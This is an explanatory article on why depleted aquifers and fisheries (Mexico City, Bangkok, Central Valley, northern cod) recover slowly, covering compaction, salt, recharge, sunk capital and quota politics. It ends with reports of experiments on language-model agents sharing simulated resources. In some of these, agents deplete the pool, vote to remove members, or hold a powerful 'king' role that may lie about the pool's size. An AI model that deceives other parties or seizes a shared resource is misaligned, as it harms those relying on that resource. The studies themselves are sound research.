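Chaussard and colleagues also found that the rate of sinking did not follow local pumping rates, which would suggest that the clay is still responding to water it lost long ago. Later work seems to disagree. Eos' *Groundwater pumping is causing Mexico City to sink* reports that a team using satellite measurements of gravity and the land surface from 2014 to 2021 concluded that pumping was the main driver. Both findings can be right, because decades of pumping lowered the pressure next to the clay and present pumping keeps it low. The clay therefore keeps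 draining, at a pace set mostly by its thickness and how easily water passes through it. In that case, a cut in pumping would do little to slow the sinking until the water level had risen a long way.

### Salt, ancient water and slow refilling

Several things can keep an aquifer depleted or unusable after pumping stops, but only compaction reduces its storage space.

Near a coast, the water level may recover while the water stays salty. Fresh groundwater floats on denser seawater, and in a simple balance it extends about 40 m below sea level for every metre the water table stands above sea level. Lowering the water table by a metre can therefore eventually let the seawater rise by about 40 m. A mixture with only 3% seawater contains about a gram of salt per litre, which is enough to spoil a well. To undo the damage, fresh water has to push the salt back out through the pores, which is harder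 than slowing its advance inland. UC Santa Barbara's *A new study in Science examines what worked when aquifers recovered* reports that in Los Angeles, a line of injection wells parallel to the coast raised groundwater levels enough to slow the salt's advance.

Some aquifers hold water that entered them thousands of years ago and now receive almost none. Recharge is the rate at which water enters an aquifer, and *Decline in Iran’s groundwater recharge* cites a global range of 0.2 to 35 mm a year for dry regions. If wells drain 30 m of sand, and a fifth of the sand's volume is water that can drain out, the wells remove the equivalent of a layer of water 6 m deep. The table shows how long recharge would take to replace that water if all pumping stopped and no water flowed out.

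| Recharge, mm a year | Time to replace 6 m of water |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30,000 years |
| 35 | About 170 years |
| 200 | 30 years |

At the lowest recharge rate, depletion is irreversible for any practical purpose by the definition used for fish stocks, even though the aquifer is undamaged. The refill time in the middle row is also longer than anyone is likely to wait. The last row, which might describe a wetter climate, shows ordinary slow refilling, similar to the recovery of a slow-growing fish stock after a closure. But a fish stock adds little in the first years and much more later, while recharge adds about the same amount every year, so an aquifer manager should be able to see progress early.

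Recharge can also change, just as a fish stock's productivity can. Across 666 Iranian aquifers, estimated recharge fell by about 35% between 2002 and 2017. An aquifer with reduced recharge would refill more slowly than it would have before, or keep losing water at a rate of pumping it could once sustain.

### Where water levels came back

The largest survey of wells so far shows that depletion is common but far from universal. Jasechko, Seybold and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally*, analysed about 170,000 wells in 1,693 aquifer systems. Since 2000 the water level had fallen by more than 10 cm a year in 36% of the systems and risen by more than 10 cm a year in 6%. For 542 systems they could also compare this century with the years from 1980 to 2000:

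| Change between the two periods | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Falling, then falling faster | 30% |
| Falling, then falling more slowly | 20% |
| Falling, then rising | 16% |
| Rising in both periods | 13% |
| Rising, then falling | The rest, about 21% |

The 16% that reversed are the most encouraging group, but the figure alone doesn't prove that any intervention worked. Jasechko and colleagues calculated that random fluctuations, with no real trend in either period, would put 12.5% of systems in the first row. By the same reasoning, chance would put 25% in the third. Recoveries are also slow. Falling water levels drop by an average of 20 cm a year, while rising levels gain an average of 5 cm. At those average rates, one year of decline takes four years to reverse.

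The evidence that people can reverse a decline comes from individual cases. *Space-Time Evolution of Land Subsidence in India* (Syed and Kumar, 2026) reports that the water level around Delhi rose by nearly 1.5 m after 2018, although rainfall was decreasing. Inside the city's administrative boundary, where the authorities had required extensive groundwater management, areas that had been sinking either began to rise or sank much more slowly. Faridabad, a town just outside the boundary, kept sinking until 2023, which makes the weather an unlikely explanation for the difference.

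*Advancing remote sensing and machine learning‐driven frameworks for groundwater withdrawal estimation* reports that managers in Arizona reversed the fall in water levels around Phoenix and Tucson and in Pinal County by diverting surface water to places where it could soak into the ground. This also greatly reduced the sinking of the land, although some delayed sinking continued. Water from the surface can reach these aquifers because they are mostly unconfined, meaning that no clay layer seals them from above.

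Bangkok's aquifers are confined between clay layers, and their water is typically more than 10,000 years old, which indicates very slow natural recharge. Yet their water levels rose within years once pumping fell. Pumping was about 1.4 million cubic metres a day in the 1980s and higher in the 1990s, but has recently been roughly half a million. Levels could recover quickly because a confined sand layer stays full while its pressure drops, so restoring the pressure takes hardly any water. With the values fitted for Bangkok's deeper sands, raising the water level by 20 m in a layer 50 m thick needs the equivalent of a layer of water only a millimetre or two deep. Refilling drained sand by 20 m would need about 4 m of water. A rising water level can therefore mean that an aquifer has regained a large volume of water or almost none.

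Bangkok also shows how little the land rises when the groundwater recovers. In the early 1980s parts of the city sank by up to 12 cm a year, and the city now sinks by about 1 cm a year on average. Soonthornrangsan and colleagues forecast about 5 cm of further sinking by 2060 at most of their 23 sites under most pumping scenarios. Even when they simulated an end to all pumping, the land rose at only five sites, by 0.5 to 10 cm, whereas the city had sunk by about 125 cm over the past century. Their model fitted the measurements reasonably well at only 15 of the sites, but satellite data also show a small rise, of 0.5 to 3 cm between 2007 and 2010.

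Japanese cities followed the same pattern. After Tokyo restricted pumping, the fastest rate of sinking fell from 24 cm a year in 1968 to about 1 cm in 2006, according to *Delta Subsidence*. ECOticias' *Japan clamped down on groundwater pumping in Osaka after the land sank* (2026) reports that Osaka sank by more than 6 feet (1.8 m) and that parts of the region are now rising by up to half an inch (1.3 cm) a year. At that rate, the ground would take about 140 years to regain the lost height, but it would almost certainly stop rising long before then because only the elastic part of the compaction can be reversed.

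### What the successful cases had in common

Jasechko (2026), in *Global cases of groundwater recovery after interventions*, reviewed 67 recoveries. In 54 of them, according to UC Santa Barbara's breakdown, people had found another source of water, usually a river. Policy or market changes, such as pumping fees, contributed to 35, and artificial recharge to 32. Most cases combined two or more of these. At least 26 recoveries also slowed the sinking of the land.

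Jasechko's review included only aquifers that had recovered, so, like Mace's list of recovered fish stocks, it shows that recovery is possible but not how often it happens. The review probably overrepresents places near rivers that could supply a substitute for groundwater. Some of the recoveries also moved the shortage downstream, because supplying a city from a river leaves less water in it.

Beijing is one of the more impressive examples of recovery. Pumping lowered the water table by more than 20 m in places between 1950 and 2000. By 2015, canals had begun to bring water from the wetter south, and the city also recycled more water and banned industrial pumping from the deep aquifers. Both the shallow and deep aquifers have begun to recover, and springs that had dried up are flowing again.

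An aquifer can also recover and then decline again. Green Bay, Wisconsin, built a pipeline from Lake Michigan in 1957, and its aquifer recovered for a while. Demand then grew, and the water level fell for decades until a second pipeline opened in 2006. Albuquerque, New Mexico, began importing river water in 2008 and drew on its recovering aquifer in the drought of 2020, but the water level stayed well above its earlier lows. If the theory holds for the clay there, that extra pumping should have caused very little permanent loss of storage.

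### Why lost storage is not a lost aquifer

An aquifer can still be usable after permanently losing some storage, because most of its usable water is usually in sand and gravel, which compact much less than clay. Soonthornrangsan and colleagues treated the compaction of Bangkok's sands as entirely elastic, with a specific storage a tenth of the elastic value for clay. Sand can compact permanently under severe stress, as it did at Wilmington, but this is probably a small part of the loss in most aquifers.

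In the worked example, the clay permanently lost 9 cm of water storage. That is about 1% of the 10 m of water that the same aquifer's sand could supply if the sand is 50 m thick and a fifth of its volume can drain. The loss in the Sacramento Valley is also small compared with total storage. Larochelle and colleagues estimate that the area they studied holds at most 18 to 42 cubic kilometres in elastic storage, the water that aquifers release by compressing slightly while they stay full. That excludes the much larger amount that can drain from the shallow sands. Losing 0.2 cubic kilometres a year is serious if it goes on for decades, but it would not empty the valley's aquifers.

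Most depleted aquifers still have storage space, because falling water tables have left a great deal of empty sand. Getting enough water into that sand is usually harder than finding space for it. Rosemary Knight, one of the researchers on the San Joaquin study, said after a wet winter that the Central Valley had lost space to store the rain, which is true of its clay. She has since recommended diverting floodwater to recharge sites near vulnerable canals and wells, because flooding the whole valley would not be feasible, according to Stanford University's *Groundwater pumping drives rapid sinking in California* (2024).

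The compaction still matters more than the lost volume suggests. Water squeezed from clay can be a large part of what people pump, and in some parts of the San Joaquin Valley it made up as much as 42% of the total, according to USGS. The clay can supply that water only once. In the worked example, the first 30 m fall in water level yields 9 cm of water from the clay, and a second fall over the same range yields 3 mm. Farmers who pump as much in the next drought as in the last one will therefore see the water level drop faster, and may sooner reach a new low that compacts the clay again. The compacted clay also lets less water through, which may slow recharge.

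Most of the recoveries that Jasechko reviewed depended on water from elsewhere, and sinking land can damage the canals that carry this water in the San Joaquin Valley. A 33-mile stretch of one canal has lost about 60% of its original capacity because the land sank, according to the Oakdale Leader's *Groundwater pumping increases subsidence, leads to damage* (2026). The canal serves 250,000 people and more than a million acres, and farms that get less water from it are likely to pump more. Cutting pumping may not be enough to meet local groundwater targets. Platt, Weingarten and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling future groundwater depletion to evaluate sustainability goals*, simulated the Central Valley's most depleted basins and found that up to 70% of the wells used to judge compliance with the 2014 law could miss their targets by 2070. Many local targets may be missed even if pumping falls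 by as much as half.

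## How economies and institutions keep a resource depleted

People can keep a resource depleted even when it could recover naturally, as farmers do when they pump more because their canal is sinking. All such mechanisms work through harvesting, so they can explain why boats return to a stock too early or why pumps keep running, but they can't explain why cod die without being caught.

### Boats and wells that are already paid for

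Suppose a fishing boat costs $100,000 a year to run and another $100,000 in loan payments. Nobody would buy it unless it could land at least $200,000 worth of fish a year. After the purchase, the owner owes the loan payments whether or not the boat leaves harbour, so fishing makes sense as long as the catch brings in more than $100,000. Economists call money that the owner can't get back "sunk capital". If catch rates fall in step with the stock, the stock can shrink to half the size that would justify a new boat before the existing boats stop fishing. If catch rates are hyperstable, with β at 0.3, it can shrink to a tenth of that size.

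*The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks* (Clark, Clarke and Munro, 1979) works out how a single owner of an overfished stock could earn the most over time. If the owner can sell unwanted boats at full price, the best plan is to close the fishery until the stock has rebuilt. If the boats have no other use, a closure is worthwhile only briefly, while the stock is severely depleted. After that, the owner earns more by fishing with the old boats as they wear out. Sunk capital therefore slows recovery, but the stock eventually reaches the same size unless someone keeps paying to replace the boats.

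A higher price also lowers the stock size at which boats stop fishing. If the price of fish doubles, the boat in the example covers its running costs with half the catch. A species with no close substitute can become more valuable as it gets scarcer, and so remain profitable to catch.

Cod is a weak example of this, because buyers can get it from many countries. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern Cod* (2026), boats landed 32,700 tonnes of northern cod in 2025, worth $75 million, or about $2,300 a tonne. The department thinks landings could be worth about $200 million in 2026 if the market is good, or about $3,400 a tonne if boats catch the whole quota. The price would be rising while northern cod became more plentiful, so scarcity off Newfoundland could not be the reason.

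### When waiting pays

Suppose that a depleted fishery earns $30 million a year and could do so forever. If it closed for 20 years, it would earn $100 million a year from then on. To compare the two, economists discount future income. At an interest rate of i, a dollar that arrives in t years is worth 1/(1 + i)^t dollars today, and a dollar a year forever is worth 1/i dollars. In millions of dollars, this gives

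fishing now = 30/i

waiting = (100/i) / (1 + i)^20

Fishing now is worth more than waiting when the interest rate is above about 6.2%. At 7%, fishing now is worth $429 million and waiting is worth $369 million. At 3%, fishing now is worth $1,000 million and waiting is worth $1,846 million.

The length of the wait matters as much as the interest rate. Under the logistic model, cod would take about 7 years in the Celtic Sea and 27 years off Newfoundland to grow from 1% to half of their carrying capacity (K), so the table adds waits of those lengths.

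| Choice | Value today at 3%, $ million | Value today at 7%, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Fish now | 1,000 | 429 |
| Wait 7 years | 2,710 | 890 |
| Wait 20 years | 1,846 | 369 |
| Wait 27 years | 1,501 | 230 |

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a sole owner may profit from fishing a slow-growing species to extinction. The owner can leave fish in the sea or sell them and invest the money, so fish are worth leaving only if they grow faster than the money would. In the logistic model, an extra tonne left in the sea adds r(1 − 2B/K) tonnes a year. Setting this equal to i, and ignoring the cost of fishing, gives the most profitable stock size:

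B = (K/2) × (1 − i/r)

At 7% interest, the most profitable stock is 44% of carrying capacity (K) for Celtic Sea cod, whose intrinsic growth rate (r) is 0.62, but only 29% for northern cod (r = 0.17). If the interest rate is higher than r, the most profitable stock is zero, although in practice the last fish may cost too much to catch.

Clark's rule also shows that a shorter closure can be worth more than either fishing now or waiting 20 years. The figures for those two choices fit a stock with r = 0.12 that is at 8% of K and would rebuild to half of K in 20 years. At 7% interest, the most profitable size for that stock is 21% of K. The stock would reach that size after a nine-year closure, and the fishery would then earn $66 million a year, which is worth $511 million today.

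Including fishing costs strengthens the case for rebuilding, because boats catch fish more cheaply from a large stock. *Economics of overexploitation revisited* (Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, 2007) studied four fisheries, including one for the long-lived, slow-growing orange roughy. In all four, the stock that gave the largest discounted profit was bigger than B_MSY.

Quaas, Froese and colleagues (2012), in *Fishing industry borrows from natural capital at high shadow interest rates*, calculated the interest rate at which the 2010 quota would have been the most profitable for each of 13 European stocks. If the stocks were managed in the best possible way afterwards, the rates ranged from 16% for Norway pout to 220% for North Sea saithe. Under a simpler rule for later years, they ranged from 10% to 93%. Market rates were below 6%, so lower quotas would have been an excellent investment. But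 these rates apply to a small cut in one year's catch and don't show that a 20-year closure would be profitable.

Ordinary impatience therefore explains little of this overfishing. A better explanation is that the people who give up fish may not be the ones who catch them later. Suppose interest is 3%, but a fisher also has a 5% chance each year of losing access to the fishery. Together these work like an interest rate of a little over 8%, which is too high for the 20-year wait to be worthwhile. Hilborn similarly argues in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) that managing for profit works only where individuals or groups have their own share of the catch, not where boats race each other for it.

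### Expanding in good years but not shrinking in bad ones

*Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, 1993) describes a ratchet effect in fisheries whose stocks fluctuate, in which investment grows unrestrained in good years and strong pressure then prevents cuts in bad ones. A run of good years encourages people to buy boats and build processing plants. When catches fall back to normal, many jobs are at risk and the industry asks the government for help. The resulting subsidies may be meant as temporary, but they keep too many boats fishing.

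Newfoundland followed this pattern after Canada extended its fishing limit in 1977. Schrank and Roy (2013), in *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium*, report that political pressure made it impossible to control the number of people entering the fishery. A financial crisis followed in 1982, and the federal and provincial governments merged the offshore companies into Fishery Products International, which they sold to private investors in 1987. The rescue kept rural plants open. The overestimates of the stock also made it seem able to support an industry that large.

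After the 1992 closure, the government offered displaced workers $225 a week. It expected 9,000 fishers and 10,000 plant workers to qualify, at a cost of about $220 million a year, but the actual numbers were higher. In 1994 the government replaced this programme with a larger one, The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy, which had a budget of $1.9 billion for all of Atlantic Canada.

Income support can help or hinder the recovery of a depleted stock. Payments to people who have stopped fishing make a closure easier to bear, but they may also keep crews waiting for the fishery to reopen. Employment insurance gives people who fish part of the year a reason to stay in the fishery. Schrank and Roy estimate that inshore crew members earned about $10,000 a year from fishing and about twice that with employment insurance. They estimate that the inshore fishery would have been very small without the insurance.

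Even so, the industry shrank a great deal:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Inshore vessels | 15,360 (1990) | 6,780 (2010) |
| Fish plants | 221 (1990) | 83 (2012) |
| Plant workers | 25,160 (1990) | 9,214 (2012) |
| Certified fishers | 14,500 (1997) | 10,371 (2012) |

The decline in inshore fishing businesses after 1996 is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the ratchet. That year the federal government issued 5,450 "core" licences for inshore businesses and promised never to issue more. It then bought some back, paying an average of $101,000 each in the last round before 2000. From 2008 it also let one core business buy another if they retired a licence and a vessel registration. By 2010, 3,806 core businesses were left. Schrank and Roy thought that a promise like this would have failed in 1977. It held after 1996 partly because the collapse had already driven so many people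 out, and young people no longer expected to find work in fishing.

With fewer licences, fewer people need the government to keep the quota high. The catch may not fall, though, because the remaining boats can each catch more.

### The shift to crab and shrimp

Snow crab and northern shrimp replaced cod as the basis of Newfoundland's fishing industry. According to Schrank and Roy, boats landed about $152 million of snow crab and $179 million of shrimp in 2010. Cod brought in $8 million for boats under 35 feet and was no longer important to larger ones. The whole fishery was worth much more than before the moratorium, but shellfish needed fewer workers. The president of the fishing union FFAW-Unifor told Forward (*In cod we trust*, 2026) that the plant in Port Union had employed about 1,000 people before the closure and 200 after it reopened for shrimp.

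For two decades, this shift probably eased the pressure on cod. It gave many boats another use, the condition under which Clark and colleagues found a long closure worthwhile. It also gave the industry less reason to want the cod back, since cod eat shrimp. Schrank and Roy wondered what besides sentimentality motivated efforts to restore the cod fishery, but added that cod might save the industry if warmer water drove out the shellfish. The inshore cod fishery of 1998 to 2002 shows that some pressure remained, perhaps because the smallest boats had less access to shellfish income.

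The effect may now be reversing. Crab sales were still far larger in 2025, at $708 million against $62 million for cod by Forward's figures. But Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Government of Canada announces 2026 snow crab management decision* (2026) lists quota cuts of 18% off northeastern Newfoundland and 20% off Labrador, and researchers expect the crab to move north as the water warms. Income from crab paid for much of the fleet that can now turn to cod. Forward describes Stephen Ryan, a fisher who has worked mostly on crab and recently fitted a 64-foot boat with an automatic line system for cod.

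### The argument over the 2026 quota

The 2026 commercial quota was 59,000 tonnes, although Oceans North had advised limiting removals to 42,867 tonnes. The two figures are not directly comparable because removals include all catches, including recreational and foreign fishing. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts total removals under the new quota at more than 65,000 tonnes, about 22,000 tonnes above the level Oceans North advised.

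The Government of Canada argued that the stock was in the Healthy Zone and that boats would take only 12% of it. It also wanted a year-round fishery and more work for crews and plants. Tyler Eddy told Forward that recent catches had taken 5% to 7% of the stock a year, well below a common international standard of about 20%, and he did not expect the new quota to harm the stock. That standard may be too high for northern cod, which Rose and colleagues thought could sustain a yearly catch of about 10% of its biomass. The government's 12% appears to be a share of the spawning stock alone, so it would be a smaller share of the total biomass.

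Oceans North wanted the growth to last longer first. It also pointed to uncertainty in the assessment model and to the total number of fish people were killing. A month earlier, the government had extended the poorly monitored recreational fishery to seven days a week. Oceana Canada added that the stock had few older fish and limited food.

The extra biological risk is moderate, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's projections. With yearly removals of 64,301 tonnes, the stock has a 60% chance of being in the Healthy Zone in 2029, compared with 68% at 42,867 tonnes and 79% with no fishing.

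The gain from waiting depends on how large the stock could become (K), which is also central to the dispute over its limit reference point (LRP). If K is about 1.2 million tonnes, twice the department's current B_MSY, the logistic model with r = 0.17 implies that an extra tonne left in the sea adds less than 2% a year. If K is 2.5 million tonnes, the low end of the historic range, it adds nearly 10%. The quota looks sensible at the lower K, but at the higher one it looks as if it would allow fishing too soon. Neither figure includes the value of the extra fish as insurance against a bad year.

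Schijns (2025) made a much more optimistic case for waiting in *Canada Needs a Reality Check on Northern Cod “Recovery”*. Schijns recommended catches of around 13,000 tonnes and cited an Oceana Canada analysis in which a fully rebuilt fishery could support 16 times as many jobs and create five times as much economic value within a decade. A fivefold gain after ten years would justify even a complete closure at any interest rate below about 17%. But growth that fast would probably require far more capelin, which managers can't guarantee.

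Much of the lobbying was about who would get the fish. FFAW-Unifor (2026) welcomed the inshore fleet's 41,300 tonnes but objected to the larger offshore share. The Nunatsiavut Government, which represents Labrador Inuit, called its share unacceptable. Such disputes push the quota up, because a minister can satisfy more groups by raising it. The 2026 decision cut the inshore share from 80% to 70%, but inshore boats gained 10,900 tonnes because the quota grew. If it had stayed at 38,000 tonnes, they would have lost 3,800.

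The northern cod fishery now offers a new test of the ratchet. In 2025 the industry asked for higher quotas partly to expand processing capacity, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod commercial fishery* (2025). Baird Maritime's *Canadian groundfish industry says new northern cod quota falls short of potential* reports that the offshore companies wanted 49,000 tonnes that year and complained that the 38,000-tonne quota was too low. The quota has more than tripled in two years. Schrank and Roy predicted in 2013 that the government would be able to resist pressure to expand if optimism returned. The increase alone doesn't prove them wrong, since the stock has grown and the number of core licences is still capped. If capelin declined, the cod stock stopped growing and the quota stayed the same, that would be evidence against their prediction. The 2026 plan lasts only one year,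 so the minister will have a chance to lower the quota.

### Orchards, cheap power and water rights

Groundwater users face similar pressures. A farmer who grows tomatoes can leave the field empty in a drought, but an almond orchard needs water every year. The trees take about three years to bear a crop and then produce for roughly another 20, so a farmer who lets them die loses a large investment. When a drought reduces the supply from rivers, farmers make up the difference from wells. This is also when the groundwater level is most likely to reach a new low and permanently compress the clay.

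Deeper water takes more energy to lift, but even full-price electricity only weakly restrains almond growers from pumping it. Raising a cubic metre of water by 100 m takes 0.27 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.55 with a pump that is 50% efficient. An orchard that needs a metre of water a year uses 10,000 cubic metres per hectare. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, pumping that much costs about $550 a hectare from a depth of 100 m and $1,100 from 200 m, while almonds can bring in several thousand dollars a hectare.

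Subsidised power removes the restraint that rising pumping costs would impose as the water table falls. Several Indian states, including Punjab, have given farmers free or nearly free electricity for their pumps. If a farmer pays nothing or a flat fee, pumping another cubic metre costs no more from 200 m than from 20 m. The farmer still has to pay for a deeper well when the old one runs dry, but once the well is drilled, that cost no longer discourages pumping.

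Water law can also discourage saving water. In many western US states, people who don't use their full water right for several years, often five, may lose the unused part. The rule was meant to stop people from claiming water they didn't need. In a depleted aquifer, it can lead farmers to pump water they don't need in wet years so that they keep the right to use it in dry years.

Better knowledge may not be enough to change this. Ludwig and colleagues point out that irrigation made the soil of ancient Sumer so salty that farmers replaced wheat with barley, which tolerates salt better. In 1899 the soil scientist E. W. Hilgard warned that planned irrigation in California would have similar results, but people ignored him.

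### How some institutions cut use

Ludwig and colleagues go too far in calling overexploitation inevitable, since they describe Pacific salmon as a partial exception. Managers let more salmon spawn and reduced catches on the high seas. Alaska then had record catches, though favourable ocean conditions helped.

Cuts are easier when people have another way to earn a living or another source of water. Most of the aquifer recoveries that Jasechko reviewed depended on water from elsewhere. Newfoundland had shellfish and, from 1997, offshore oil, which Schrank and Roy credit with much of the fall in unemployment. But not everyone there benefited. Unemployment in 2012 was 7.2% around the capital, St. John's, but 18.8% on the rural Burin Peninsula, and the province lost 11% of its population between 1991 and 2006.

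Farmers in Sheridan 6, an area of northwestern Kansas, agreed to use about 20% less groundwater from 2013 to 2017, although they had no new source of water. State law made the limits binding, and meters on the wells showed whether neighbours were keeping to them. Each farmer received an allowance for the full five years, so water saved in a wet year was still available in a dry one. Kansas had also stopped cancelling unused groundwater rights in areas closed to new users. The farmers pumped even less than the plan allowed, but the water table continued to fall, though more slowly.

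## What experiments show about AI agents sharing a resource

The Kansas farmers could talk to each other, check each other's meters and rely on the state to enforce their limits. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether AI agents show similar restraint when they share a simulated resource, and whether talking and making rules helps them. The agents in most of these experiments run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

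### The GovSim fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that much of this work builds on. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then reveals the catches and lets the agents talk. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the 100-tonne limit, so a group that starts with a full lake can catch 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 tonnes each. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river, use the same arithmetic.

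Most models of the time failed to sustain the resource. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never kept it going for 12 months, and the best model, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs. Agents running on Llama-3-8B, a small model, emptied the resource in the first month and got 20 units each. With restraint, each could have earned 120 over the year.

Poor reasoning about regrowth explains part of this. When Piatti and colleagues asked individual models how much to take, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time, and models that did better on such questions also kept the resource going for longer. A hint about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount made the resource last four months longer on average. Agents running on the four best models overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk to each other.

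One view of these results is that agents overharvest because each serves only its own user or cannot foresee the effect on the stock, so collapses will become more common as agents spread. A more hopeful view is that the early models were weak, and that better models, communication and enforceable rules largely solve the problem.

### How much better models help

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months in every run, while the smaller models collapsed within about two months. Nearly all the models succeeded when the researchers kept the equations the same but replaced the fish with household rubbish that the agents had to clear, so arithmetic alone does not explain the smaller models' failure.

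A few weak agents can cause an otherwise capable group to deplete a shared resource. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent sustained the lake's fish stock in every run, because the weaker agent cut its catch after the others explained the problem. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock survived in only one run in three. With three, it collapsed in the first month of every run, before discussion could help.

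Later models do better in similar fisheries, though not reliably. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. With plentiful fish and no formal rules, 72.5% of groups kept the fishery going for 12 rounds.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports even better results for agents with equal power. Four agents shared a pool of $120 that doubled each round, and five of the six models in the main results kept it going in every run. One of them was GPT-4o-mini, which had failed in the first month of GovSim, so the rules of the game probably matter as much as the models. In Borah's game, an agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of what remains in the pool, so taking another $3 earns it only 25 cents more that round. In GovSim, an agent keeps its whole catch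 and earns nothing directly from the fish it leaves.

### A reserve that the agents could have kept

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups that emptied a shared resource could have avoided emptying it. Four agents each managed the electricity of one household, which had a surplus by day and a larger need at night. They shared a reserve of up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) that refilled along the same logistic curve as a fish stock, fastest when half full. Each agent's goal was to keep its own power on. The agents could not talk to each other and did not know that the run would last 24 rounds.

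The households together needed 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The researchers changed only how fast it refilled. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was, averaged over the run, for small models from OpenAI and Google and for xAI's Grok 4.3.

| Fastest possible refill, kWh a round | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
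| 10.00 | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 | 39% | 46% | 58% |

When the reserve refilled most slowly, 29 of 30 groups effectively emptied it. The shortage was 1.83 kWh a night, so each household could have covered its share by giving up about half a kWh of the 3 kWh it could do without.

Selfishness alone does not explain the outcome. The researchers calculated what a single planner would do for all four households, and how four self-interested households would act. The planner kept the reserve, and so did the self-interested households if they discounted the future by about 6% a round or less. The AI agents' results resembled those of households with a discount rate of roughly 9% to 11%. Impatience could explain this, but so could poor planning, a misunderstanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate.

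More reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall at the slowest refill rate from 46% to 10%, but made no clear difference to the other two models.

### Large groups and unequal power

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups. Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote harvesting strategies as computer programs, which the researchers then ran in groups of up to 256. The researchers told the models to serve the group when writing half the strategies and to be selfish when writing the other half.

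In one resource game, each program takes either an equal share of the stock or half of that share. A full stock regrows completely if all the programs take half shares, but it is gone in one round if they all take full shares. The growth equation implies that the stock declines toward zero unless more than two-thirds of the programs take half shares.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could see what others earned and tended to copy whichever model and instruction paid better.

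| Size of each group | Users who chose the group-minded instruction | Earnings, on a scale from worst (0%) to best possible (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 91% |
| 64 | 19% | 15% |

This is probably because some small groups contain only group-minded programs by chance, and those programs earn so much that other users copy them. If half of all programs are group-minded, one in 16 groups of four will contain only group-minded programs, compared with about one in 18 billion billion groups of 64. The result probably overstates the danger for agents that can negotiate, because these programs could not talk to each other or tell who had overharvested.

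Unequal power can lead even a small group to deplete its shared pool. In Borah's other games, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. This agent is either a "boss", with the same limit as everyone else, or a "king", which may take everything that is left. Across 11 models, the share of runs in which the pool survived was 34.5% lower with a boss and 72.7% lower with a king than under equal power. It was 87.3% lower when the king could also lie about the size of the pool.

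Models could deplete the shared pool even when they understood the problem. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions, yet its pool lasted only one round in the game with a king. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run with equal power or a boss, but in no run with a king. GPT-4o preserved it in all five runs with an honest king, so collapse under a king was not inevitable. The pool collapsed sooner when the powerful agent took more.

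### Agents that make their own rules

Rehm's agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the simulation enforced any law that won a majority. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. The table shows the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving.

| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
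|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five agents over the whole run | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five agents | 0% | 2.5% |

Even the gain under plenty could be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of tests. The agents' score for overshooting the sustainable catch fell only from 20.8% to 19.8%.

When there were too few fish, a group without savings had to shrink or let some members starve. Agents often proposed laws to remove members but rarely passed them. In a controlled test, one such law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent who would be removed, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. The power to make binding rules did not help groups that were unwilling to use it. Before 1992, Canada's government also had the power to cut northern cod quotas, but it repeatedly set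 them above the scientists' target.

Two changes raised survival under the worst scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%. One was letting the agents reason for longer, which made them propose and pass more removals. The other was giving them a shared treasury that started with 100 units. Only 11 of the 40 groups with a treasury survived without anyone starving, but ten of those kept all five members by voting to share out the savings. The treasury let those ten groups take less without anyone going short, much as substitute water supplies did in most aquifer recoveries.

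### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used stronger models and more realistic tasks. It compared one agent that served all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios involved a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a shared program, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings.

The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, with Claude Sonnet 5 in brackets. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The third shows how often the clinic both saw an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who was displaced.

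| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, able to send messages |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% (32%) | 30% (12%) |
| Queue for code changes | 92% (93%) | 81% (78%) |
| Clinic calendar | 84% (74%) | 71% (65%) |

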